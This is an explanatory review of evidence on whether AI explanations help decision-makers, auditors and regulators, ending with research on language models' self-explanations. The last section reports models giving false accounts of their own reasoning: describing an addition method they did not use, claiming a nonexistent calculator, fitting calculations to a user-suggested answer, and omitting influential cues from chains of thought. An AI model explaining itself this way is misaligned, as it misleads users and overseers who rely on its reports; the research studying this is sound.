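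Many studies of explanations measure only trust. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of the studies it covers as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactual explanations higher than LIME and another attribution method for understanding, trust and satisfaction. In another, 97 clinicians gave GradCAM heat maps high marks for trust and clarity. Such ratings don't show whether anyone would make better diagnoses with these explanations.

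The officer should follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. This target covers only whether the answer is correct, not whether the decision is fair or whether the applicant can use the explanation.

### How agreement can rise while accuracy stays the same

Suppose the officer decides 100 applications, and the model is right about 80 of them. Each decision is yes or no, so whenever he overrules a wrong recommendation he gets the right answer.

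| | Follows the model when it is right | Follows the model when it is wrong | Total agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 | 64 + 12 = 76 |
| With explanations | 70 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 84 | 70 + 6 = 76 |

The explanations lead him to accept six more correct recommendations and six more wrong ones, so his agreement with the model rises by 12 points but his accuracy doesn't change. He also becomes worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. Without explanations he followed 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, and with them he follows 87.5% and 70%.

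More generally, let p be the model's accuracy, a the share of right recommendations he follows, and b the share of wrong ones. His accuracy is then

pa + (1 − p)(1 − b).

If an explanation only makes him more compliant, so that a and b both rise by Δ, his accuracy changes by (2p − 1)Δ. With a model that is right 80% of the time, a 10-point rise in compliance adds 6 points to his accuracy, even though he is no better at spotting mistakes. A rise in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that explanations helped people judge when to rely on the model.

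Much of the early favourable evidence has this weakness, because people in the studies could have improved just by copying the model more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the model alone would nearly always have done better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. In another, people's estimates of house prices were off by $331,000 on average without help and $232,000 with it, while the model's were off by $200,000.

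The problem is worst when the model is never wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, which it lists as a limitation. Because p was 1, any increase in compliance counted as an increase in accuracy.

### When people and model are equally good

Bansal and colleagues designed an experiment in which copying the model's answers wouldn't be enough. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the model, with 84% accuracy on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT, was about as accurate as an unaided person. The largest bonuses on the review tasks required accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach by always following the model. The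 researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each condition.

Some participants worked alone. Others saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, a percentage estimate of how likely it was to be right. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either words highlighted by LIME or a phrase picked by a human expert, and for the LSAT it was a short written argument based on a preparation book.

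On beer reviews, people who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were 89% accurate, better than the model alone or people alone (82%). When LIME's highlights were added to the recommended answer, people were 88% accurate. No type of explanation led to significantly better decisions than confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

This flat average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and the LSAT when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% over showing only the model's confidence, even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes there were obvious to people, who may have learned from them to be careful.

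The researchers also tried arguing for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their final decisions weren't significantly better. Improving those decisions is hard because the model was still right about 18 of 25 reviews in the less confident half, so a person who becomes generally suspicious will reject many good answers. In the more confident half, it was right about 24 of 25, and people had no warning of the one mistake. The difference between the halves also shows how informative a confidence score can be without an explanation.

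Better-written explanations didn't help either. On beer reviews, 53% of participants found the expert's version of these two-sided explanations useful, against 38% for LIME's, but accuracy was no higher. In a sample of written comments, 138 people said they had used the explanations. Only 17 of them said they had done so to check the model's reasoning, while 29 had used the highlights to skim the review.

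### Seeing the whole formula

The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make it harder to blame these results on unfaithful explanations, such as LIME's approximations of a model. Their model was a linear formula, the kind of interpretable model that Rudin recommends, and some participants saw all of it rather than an approximation.

Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated what apartments had sold for. In the basic design, the model used either two features (square footage and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants either saw the formula or didn't. Every group saw the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

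People who saw the two-feature formula understood the model and were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, although everyone would have done better by copying the model.

More surprisingly, people who saw the formula corrected one of its bad estimates less than people who didn't, and the same thing happened in the second experiment. The estimate was for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. It was far too high because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. Anyone who saw the formula could in principle have spotted this.

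In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees the model's estimate of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the model a weight of 0.5. People gave the simple, visible model no more weight than the complicated, hidden one. But this time, seeing the formula did not make them worse at correcting the model's estimates for unusual apartments, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment carefully.

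The fourth experiment tested that idea by warning some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their corrections, and seeing the formula harmed only the participants who weren't warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloads people with numbers and distracts them from the case itself. The participants were laypeople working with one kind of model, so loan officers might do better. Still, the experiments show that a completely faithful account of a model can make people worse at catching its mistakes.

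### Doctors and a biased model

Professionals might notice bad reasons that laypeople miss. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They diagnosed two patients alone, three with help from a standard model and three with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw explanations, shown as heat maps over the X-rays.

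Alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the standard model, accuracy rose slightly more when clinicians also saw heat maps, but the two intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence for the maps. With the biased model, Jabbour and colleagues estimated the benefit of the maps at 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without a model.

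*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith published by the researchers' university, describes a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps revealed this bias by highlighting features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age and has nothing to do with pneumonia. Such a map would have helped a developer looking for shortcuts in the model, but it didn't keep clinicians from being misled when diagnosing a patient. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

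The imaging review describes a smaller study in which heat maps helped specialists similarly little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with a model's prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the map was added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

### Pooling the experiments

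*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with a model's help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the model (g = −0.23). Neither result differed significantly with or without explanations, or with or without the model's confidence shown. The team suggests that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and confidence displays and more to which tasks people and models share, and how they share them.

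This doesn't prove that explanations have no effect. The experiments varied widely, and an average over heat maps, word highlights and written arguments could hide some that help and others that harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that explanations work differently with different types of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

Who was better at the task did make a clear difference. When people outperformed the model, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the model outperformed people, the combination did worse than the model alone (g = −0.54). One experiment illustrates this with models that were 73% accurate on different tasks. People who could identify birds with 81% accuracy reached 90% with the model's help. People who could spot fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time reached 69%, so they would have done better to copy the model every time. This is probably because people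 who are good at a task are also good at sensing when someone else has got it wrong. For explanations to help, they would have to give that ability to people who lack it.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, though, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

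That is the most favourable pooled result so far, but it deserves some caution. The researchers tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they call these analyses exploratory. Experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways from those without. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human checks were small. Most importantly, explanations could produce a larger gain over people alone merely by making people more willing to follow a model that is better than they are. The paper reports no corresponding advantage over the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

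### Explanations in fluent prose

A language model can write a convincing paragraph supporting any answer, including a wrong one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that such paragraphs cause overreliance, because people tend to believe a plausible explanation without examining its logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, because people are then most likely to reject good advice.

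*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by different styles of explanation from a language model. Explanations made people rely on the predictions more but did not meaningfully change the accuracy of their decisions. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and explanations narrowed that gap. The officer's invented figures show the same pattern. The most persuasive style also made people much slower.

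*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of a model's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing people one after the other. On a difficult task, people were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose slightly over the course of the experiment. They had been told that the model was right about 76% of the time, so they could have done much better by copying its answers, but the explanations didn't persuade them to do so.

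These newer experiments give little reason to think that better-written explanations have solved the problem Bansal and colleagues found with highlighted words. If anything, fluent explanations make the problem more pressing, because the reasons given for a wrong answer can now look plausible.

### Making it cheaper to check

The best evidence for explanations comes from tasks where people can use them to check the model's answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, rather than following models blindly out of a fixed weakness.

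For example, suppose a wrong decision costs the loan officer $40 of his bonus, and he believes the model is wrong one time in five. A check that always catches the mistake is worth 0.2 × $40 = $8 to him. If he values the effort of checking at $12, he will reasonably skip it. An explanation that reduces the effort to $5 makes checking worthwhile, but one that reduces it only to $9 does not. An explanation can also backfire by sounding so sensible that he now thinks the model is wrong only one time in ten. A check is then worth $4 to him, so he won't make it even for $5 of effort.

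Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Solving a large maze takes a while, but if the explanation draws the proposed route, people can easily see whether it runs through a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, but not when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to check. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

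A maze is an artificial task, but *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner and colleagues, 2024) reports gains among professionals doing something close to their real work. Factory workers inspected photographs of electronic products for defects, and radiologists examined chest X-rays for lung lesions. Some saw only the model's assessment, and others also saw a heat map showing where the supposed defect or lesion was. The heat maps improved balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on faulty and on sound cases) by 7.7 percentage points for the factory workers and 4.7 for the radiologists. These gains are worthwhile, and larger than any benefit from heat maps in the neurosurgeon study or the one by Jabbour and colleagues.

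Another approach is to make people think harder about the explanation without changing it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people advice about replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the model's, some had to wait for the model's answer, and some saw it only if they asked. These arrangements reduced overreliance compared with showing the recommendation and explanation together.

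Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that picks its software by user satisfaction would tend to pick the wrong one. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Bansal and colleagues point out that a person who has to solve the problem first no longer saves any time by having a model.

### Can the user verify the answer?

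*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple theory of why explanations so often disappoint. An explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer, so describing how the model reasoned isn't enough. The paper adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation method, which limits what any future method could achieve.

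The theory fits most of the results. People can check a route through a maze by tracing it, and a worker shown a heat map of a scratch on a circuit board can check whether the scratch is there. The apartment formula let people verify the model's arithmetic, but correct arithmetic doesn't establish what an apartment will sell for. Highlighting the cheerful words in a beer review doesn't show that the rest of the review is cheerful. For an LSAT question, checking the argument for an answer may take as much thought as answering the question.

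The clinicians' results are harder for the theory to explain. A heat map on the patient's bones doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia, so the theory correctly predicts that it won't lead to the right diagnosis. But the map does give clinicians a good reason to ignore the model. If they had ignored it, they should have been about as accurate as they were alone, but they were 9.1 points less accurate. Something other than verifiability must explain the drop, such as clinicians not understanding the map or being unable to forget a number once they had seen it.

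It is also unclear why the radiologists in Senoner's experiment benefited from heat maps when the neurosurgeons did not benefit significantly. Perhaps one kind of map made the answer easier to check. To find out, researchers would need to measure ease of checking separately from the results. Otherwise, anyone could defend the theory by claiming that any explanation that failed must have been impossible to check. The maze experiments come closest to testing this, because they deliberately varied how hard it was to check the answer.

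Buçinca's results suggest that verifiability isn't enough either, because people still have to check the explanation, and they do so more often if the software slows them down. The theory seems right about what an explanation must offer, but incomplete as a prediction of what people will do with it.

Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways to judge reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person followed a recommendation that turned out right or rejected one that turned out wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if following the model was the sensible choice given what the person knew. An officer who follows a model that is right about 95% of similar applications has chosen sensibly, even if the model is wrong about this applicant.

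The second standard is more realistic for lending, because nobody can verify at the time of the decision whether an applicant will repay. An explanation can still help the officer check the facts behind the score. If it lists three late payments, he can check whether they happened, and may find that they belong to someone with the same name. But it can't show whether three late payments deserve the weight the model gives them. For that, he would do better with a record of how often the model has been right about similar applicants, and a warning when the model was trained on very few of them.

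## Do explanations help outside auditors?

Outside auditors usually learn more from testing a model's decisions directly than from explanations of them. A regulator looking for discrimination in lending, for example, often has to work with explanations that the bank has produced. The bank picks the method, its settings and the applicants it uses for comparison, and it may benefit if the explanations make its model look fair. A developer who explains her own model also chooses the method and settings, but she wants to find faults. Explanations can still help auditors find the cause of a problem, preferably when the auditors run the methods themselves.

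### When the explainer has something to lose

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want good diagnoses. A bank and an applicant it has refused have conflicting interests, because she may use the bank's explanation to challenge the refusal.

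Bordt and colleagues begin by arguing that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, and that different methods give different explanations. Even one method can produce many explanations. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person, and nothing in the mathematics determines which one a bank should send.

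The bank also chooses the model. The researchers trained two models on data from diabetes patients. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their Shapley explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, the Shapley explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of one trained on random labels. A bank with several equally accurate models could therefore choose the one that produces the most convenient explanations.

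An explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it is true, and people have most reason to give true explanations when they expect to deal with each other again and others can check what they say. The applicant may deal with the bank only once, and she sees only one of the possible explanations. The bank has many defensible explanations to choose from, so without lying it can give her one that leaves her little to dispute. Researchers have also shown that explanations can be made to hide a model's use of a protected attribute, such as race or sex.

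An examiner acting for the applicant can check whether the bank's explanation has anything to do with the model only if she can submit files and see the results. But with that access she can test directly whether the model treats groups differently, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that she no longer needs the bank's explanations. Access to the code and training data would let her confirm that the bank ran its chosen explanation method properly, but not that it chose the right one, because no method is uniquely right.

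This is a convincing argument against relying on explanations that the bank selects. A regulator could remove some of the bank's discretion by prescribing the method, settings and comparison group in advance, though the bank would still choose the model. The claim that explanations become useless goes a little too far. An examiner who can query the model still has to decide what to test, and an explanation can suggest where to look, even if it can't rule anything out.

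Bordt and colleagues still see a use for explanations in debugging, scientific discovery and other work where all parties share a goal. They favour outside testing where interests conflict. They think that if society is unwilling to give a model's owner any discretion in a particular use, it has to forbid opaque models for that use. They expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research on the question.

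Explanations may even strengthen the bank's position. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, point out that the law asks officials and judges for reasons partly because people decide more carefully when they know they will have to justify themselves. A model calculates the same score whether or not other software will explain it later. Giving reasons also makes a decision-maker's authority easier to accept, and they conclude that explanations for the people affected mainly serve this function. Their conclusion may underrate the effect on the people who build models, since a bank might hesitate to use a feature it would have to name to applicants.

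### Can people correct unfair recommendations?

Many advocates of explanations hope that reviewers will use them to catch unfair recommendations one at a time. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 600 laypeople to read 14 short biographies and judge whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a model recommending an answer each time. The model made six mistakes, all following gender stereotypes. It labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

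A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. Another third also saw LIME highlights from a model that used job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest also saw highlights, but from a model that used words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "engineering". The two models gave identical recommendations on all 14 biographies, so their mistakes were equally unfair.

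Participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and the differences could easily be due to chance. People who saw gendered highlights overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related ones, as Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary. They were no better at identifying which recommendations to override.

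Without explanations, people mislabelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers but only 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Gendered highlights cut the gap to 9.7 points, because people mislabelled fewer women and more men. Job-related highlights widened it, yet participants rated the model with those highlights as fairer, at 3.5 out of 5 against 2.5. A reviewer who judges a model by its highlighted words may therefore trust a biased model because those words seem relevant.

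*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with a different kind of explanation. The researchers asked 48 people to grant or deny parole to candidates with profiles adapted from real criminal records. Participants decided without help, with a model's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing how biased the model was and which features contributed to the bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts.

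Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the average gap between a participant's accuracy on black and white candidates fell from 26.6 points to 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and chance produces bigger gaps over fewer decisions. The study also counted the size of each gap regardless of which group it favoured, so chance gaps in opposite directions didn't cancel out.

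An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would, by chance, show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions split evenly between two groups. The average gap would be about 19 points over 16 decisions and 14 over 32. The measured gaps are no larger. This calculation suggests that the unequal numbers of decisions could explain the whole improvement, although a simulation that Daish and colleagues ran before the study found no significant effect from them. Repeating the study with equal numbers of decisions would show whether the charts help.

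### Which fairness claims have support?

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) examined 175 articles and found seven kinds of claim about how explanations benefit fairness. The articles claimed that explanations help to achieve fairness in general, report on it, trace the sources of unfairness, reduce unfairness, inform people's judgements of fairness, make systems seem fairer, or let people apply their own ideas of fairness. They raise serious objections to these claims and find that many are vague about which method would help whom, and how.

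The general claim that explanations help auditors judge fairness is the weakest. Auditors can use error rates for each group to show that a model meets a statistical standard of fairness without any explanation, and a perfectly transparent model can still be unfair. Narrower claims have some support. In one study, researchers used LIME to check whether a classifier relied on sensitive features. They then combined versions of the classifier that each left out some features, and the combined model relied less on the sensitive ones. Critics reply that such methods can at best make a model ignore race or sex, which doesn't guarantee fair outcomes.

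The evidence on whether explanations make systems seem fairer is mixed. In one study that Deck and colleagues cite, people who got a favourable result considered it fair with almost any style of explanation. In another, people saw the system as less fair when explanations helped them understand a bias. For an auditor, that would be a success, because an explanation of an unfair model ought to make it seem less fair.

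### How a postcode can carry discrimination

Suppose a bank's model doesn't use an applicant's ethnic group as an input. It gives 40 points for a stable income and 30 for living in the west of the city, and it approves anyone with at least 60. In every district, half the people in each ethnic group have a stable income. For simplicity, assume everyone with a stable income would repay a loan and nobody else would.

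| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Live in the west | 80 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 50 |
| Approved | 40 | 10 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 80% | 20% |
| Would repay, among those approved | 100% | 100% |

An attribution gives ethnic group no share in any decision, because the model doesn't use it. For example, a woman from group B who has a stable income and lives in the east scores 40. Compared with an approved applicant who scores 70, her Shapley values are 0 for income and −30 for postcode. This describes the model accurately, but it reveals discrimination only to someone who knows where the two groups live and thinks to ask whether postcode is standing in for ethnicity.

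The pattern would be harder to spot if the model used ten features that are correlated with living in the west, such as shopping habits, and gave 3 points for each. If these features always occurred together, every decision would stay the same, but no single feature would stand out in the explanation.

The auditor can test outcomes without a theory about postcodes. The auditor counts approvals and finds that the bank accepts 40% of group A and 10% of group B. Differences in repayment don't explain the gap, because the bank accepts 80% of the people in group A who would repay and only 20% of those in group B. But the auditor has to know each applicant's group, which the bank may not have recorded.

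### What outcome tests miss

The last row of the table shows that the choice of test matters. A test of predictive parity compares how often approved applicants repay, and it shows no disparity here because everyone the bank approves in both groups would repay. A bank that could choose the fairness measure would have the same kind of discretion as one that chooses the explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews proofs that several common standards can't all hold when groups differ in how often they repay. Someone therefore has to decide which standard matters, and that isn't a technical question.

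Outcome tests also require knowing the right answers. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an auditor working with real loan files couldn't fill in the third row without making assumptions.

Even a clear gap doesn't reveal its cause. Here an attribution can help, if it explains the gap rather than one applicant's score. Daish and colleagues describe a way to do this, though the charts in their experiment didn't use it. The auditor measures the gap S, shuffles one feature at random among the applicants, runs the model again and calculates

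contribution of the feature = S − average gap after shuffling.

In the example, S is 30 percentage points. Shuffling the postcodes gives each group an average approval rate of 25%, so the gap disappears and postcode gets a contribution of 30. Shuffling incomes leaves the rates at 40% and 10%, so income gets 0. The auditor has traced the gap to postcode without having suspected postcode beforehand. But if several features carried the same information, shuffling one at a time could again understate their combined effect.

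Popoola and Sheppard describe a fault that can exist without any gap in outcomes. They imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The bank approves both, but its model counts debt more heavily against one and gives the other more credit for income.

Suppose a bank starts every applicant at 20 points and approves those who reach 60. A stable income adds 60 points in group A and 55 in group B, and each existing loan subtracts 10 points in group A and 15 in group B. With a stable income and one loan, an applicant from group A scores 70 and one from group B scores 60, so the bank approves both. With two loans, they score 60 and 45, and the bank approves only the applicant from group A. An auditor whose files included no applicants with two loans would find no difference in outcomes.

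An explanation might show the different weights, but Popoola and Sheppard hold that post-hoc methods can't certify that a model uses the same reasoning for both groups. In this example the auditor doesn't need an explanation. She can take a file, change only the group, and repeat this with different numbers of loans. The test works because the model takes group as an input. If a postcode stood in for group, she would first have to recognise that, then change the postcode instead.

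### How much access do auditors need?

All the tests above require the auditor to run the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, which lets them submit inputs and see outputs. Such tests work for any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. They also show how the model behaves in practice, provided the auditor gets the same version as the public.

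In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than this minimum. The two positions are compatible, and which matters more depends on the model. An auditor can test a model with two yes-or-no features on every possible input, but nobody can test a language model on every text it might receive.

An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, instead of guessing. She can also alter the network's internal activity and see what happens, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to check for abilities that ordinary questions didn't reveal.

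The training data and documentation can reveal facts that queries alone can't. In the postcode example, old loan files might show that loan officers used to turn down people from the east, and the model learned to copy them. Internal records might show that the bank tested a version without postcodes, found it just as accurate and didn't use it. Both facts could matter more to a regulator than a list of Shapley values.

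Developers have legitimate reasons to object to giving auditors access. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, the training data may contain personal information, and the documentation may contain trade secrets, which courts also have to weigh against an applicant's need to know. Each additional auditor who holds a copy also increases the risk of theft.

These risks are reasons to control access rather than refuse it. An auditor could send her tests to run on the developer's computers and receive only the results. Or she could work at the developer's offices on a machine with no outside connection, under a contract that allows her to disclose what she sees only in an agreed report.

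Supervised access brings back some of the conflict that Bordt and colleagues describe. A developer who can watch every query learns what the auditor is looking for, and could fix those cases without fixing the underlying problem. A developer who can veto the report could suppress an embarrassing result. The terms of access therefore need to specify who sees the queries and who decides what the auditor may publish. A regulator can insist on this more easily than a firm the developer has hired.

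Auditors also need staff and money to use deeper access. Bordt and colleagues warn that even with the code and data, outsiders may find it very difficult or impossible to retrain a system that a large team built. For a credit model, a small regulator would probably do better with unlimited queries, reliable group labels and repayment records than with weights it lacks the staff and money to study. For a language model, deeper access may well be worth the cost, and blind audits can test whether it is.

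## Can a language model explain its own answers?

Users can ask a language model, unlike a credit-scoring formula, to explain its answer in plain English. The explanation is often informative, but it is not guaranteed to describe how the model reached the answer. Reasoning that the model writes before it answers is more credible, especially on problems it can't solve without writing anything down.

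### Before the answer and after it

Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and recommend decisions. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running the whole network on all the text so far to produce each one. If it first writes a chain of thought about the applicant's income and debts, that text can affect the recommendation that follows. If it writes "refuse" straight away and explains only when the applicant asks why, the explanation cannot have affected the recommendation.

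When a language model explains an earlier answer, it continues the text in a way that its training made likely, so the explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the calculation that produced the answer. Traces of that calculation remain in the network, but ordinary training does little to make the model report them.

A chain of thought can also mislead. The decision may be almost fixed after the first pass through the network, before the model writes the paragraph about income that leads up to it. Or the applicant's postcode may influence which facts the model mentions and how much weight it gives them, even though the text never mentions the postcode. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes this second possibility and warns that readers who check such a text for logical gaps may find none.

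Many researchers nevertheless treat the text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to make models interpretable. The count was 16 of 42 for medical papers and 17 of 27 for papers on autonomous systems.

### How a model added 36 and 59

A clear example of a wrong self-explanation comes from arithmetic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a stand-in for the model from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than its neurons, and traced which features influenced which. They then suppressed some of them in the original model to check that the effects were real.

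When the model adds 36 and 59, it runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the sum must end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model's explanation differs from its actual method because it learned the two in different ways. Training adjusted its weights towards whatever produced correct sums, while it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts. Other models also add in ways that aren't taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the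 models add by manipulating these helices.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at reasoning written before an answer. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal activity matched its written reasoning. However, the model can't directly calculate the cosine of 23,423. In one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers saw no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user said that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the supposed calculation changed to fit it.

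These cases prove that self-explanations can be false, but they don't show how often this happens. The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the team chose successful examples to publish. They also had a good idea of what they would find in the cosine examples before they looked.

### Planting a cue

Researchers estimate how often a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer by asking the same question with and without a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when the cue is present, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue.

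A test might have 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The tester records the model's answers, then asks each question again, adding that a professor favours an option the model didn't choose. The model keeps its answer on 130 questions, switches to the professor's option on 60, and switches to one of the two remaining options on 10. In 21 of the 60 cases, the model's reasoning includes the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The usual score is 21/60, or 35%.

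The 10 stray switches suggest that the model sometimes changes its answer by chance. That is about 5 for each remaining option, so about 5 of the 60 switches would probably have happened without the professor's remark. If the reasoning in those 5 cases doesn't mention him, the corrected score is 21/55, or 38%. The 130 unchanged answers don't count, because the remark had no visible effect for the model to report.

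Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they gave models hard reasoning tasks and biased the prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by putting the right answers to the sample questions in a consistent position. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations didn't mention it.

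Those experiments came before reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Chen and colleagues tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of cue. When a cue changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit cues more often, the cues appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

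Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and similar cues. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and Young scored their reasoning in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning had depended on the cue. In the second, Young searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said" and passed the case to three other models only if the search found nothing.

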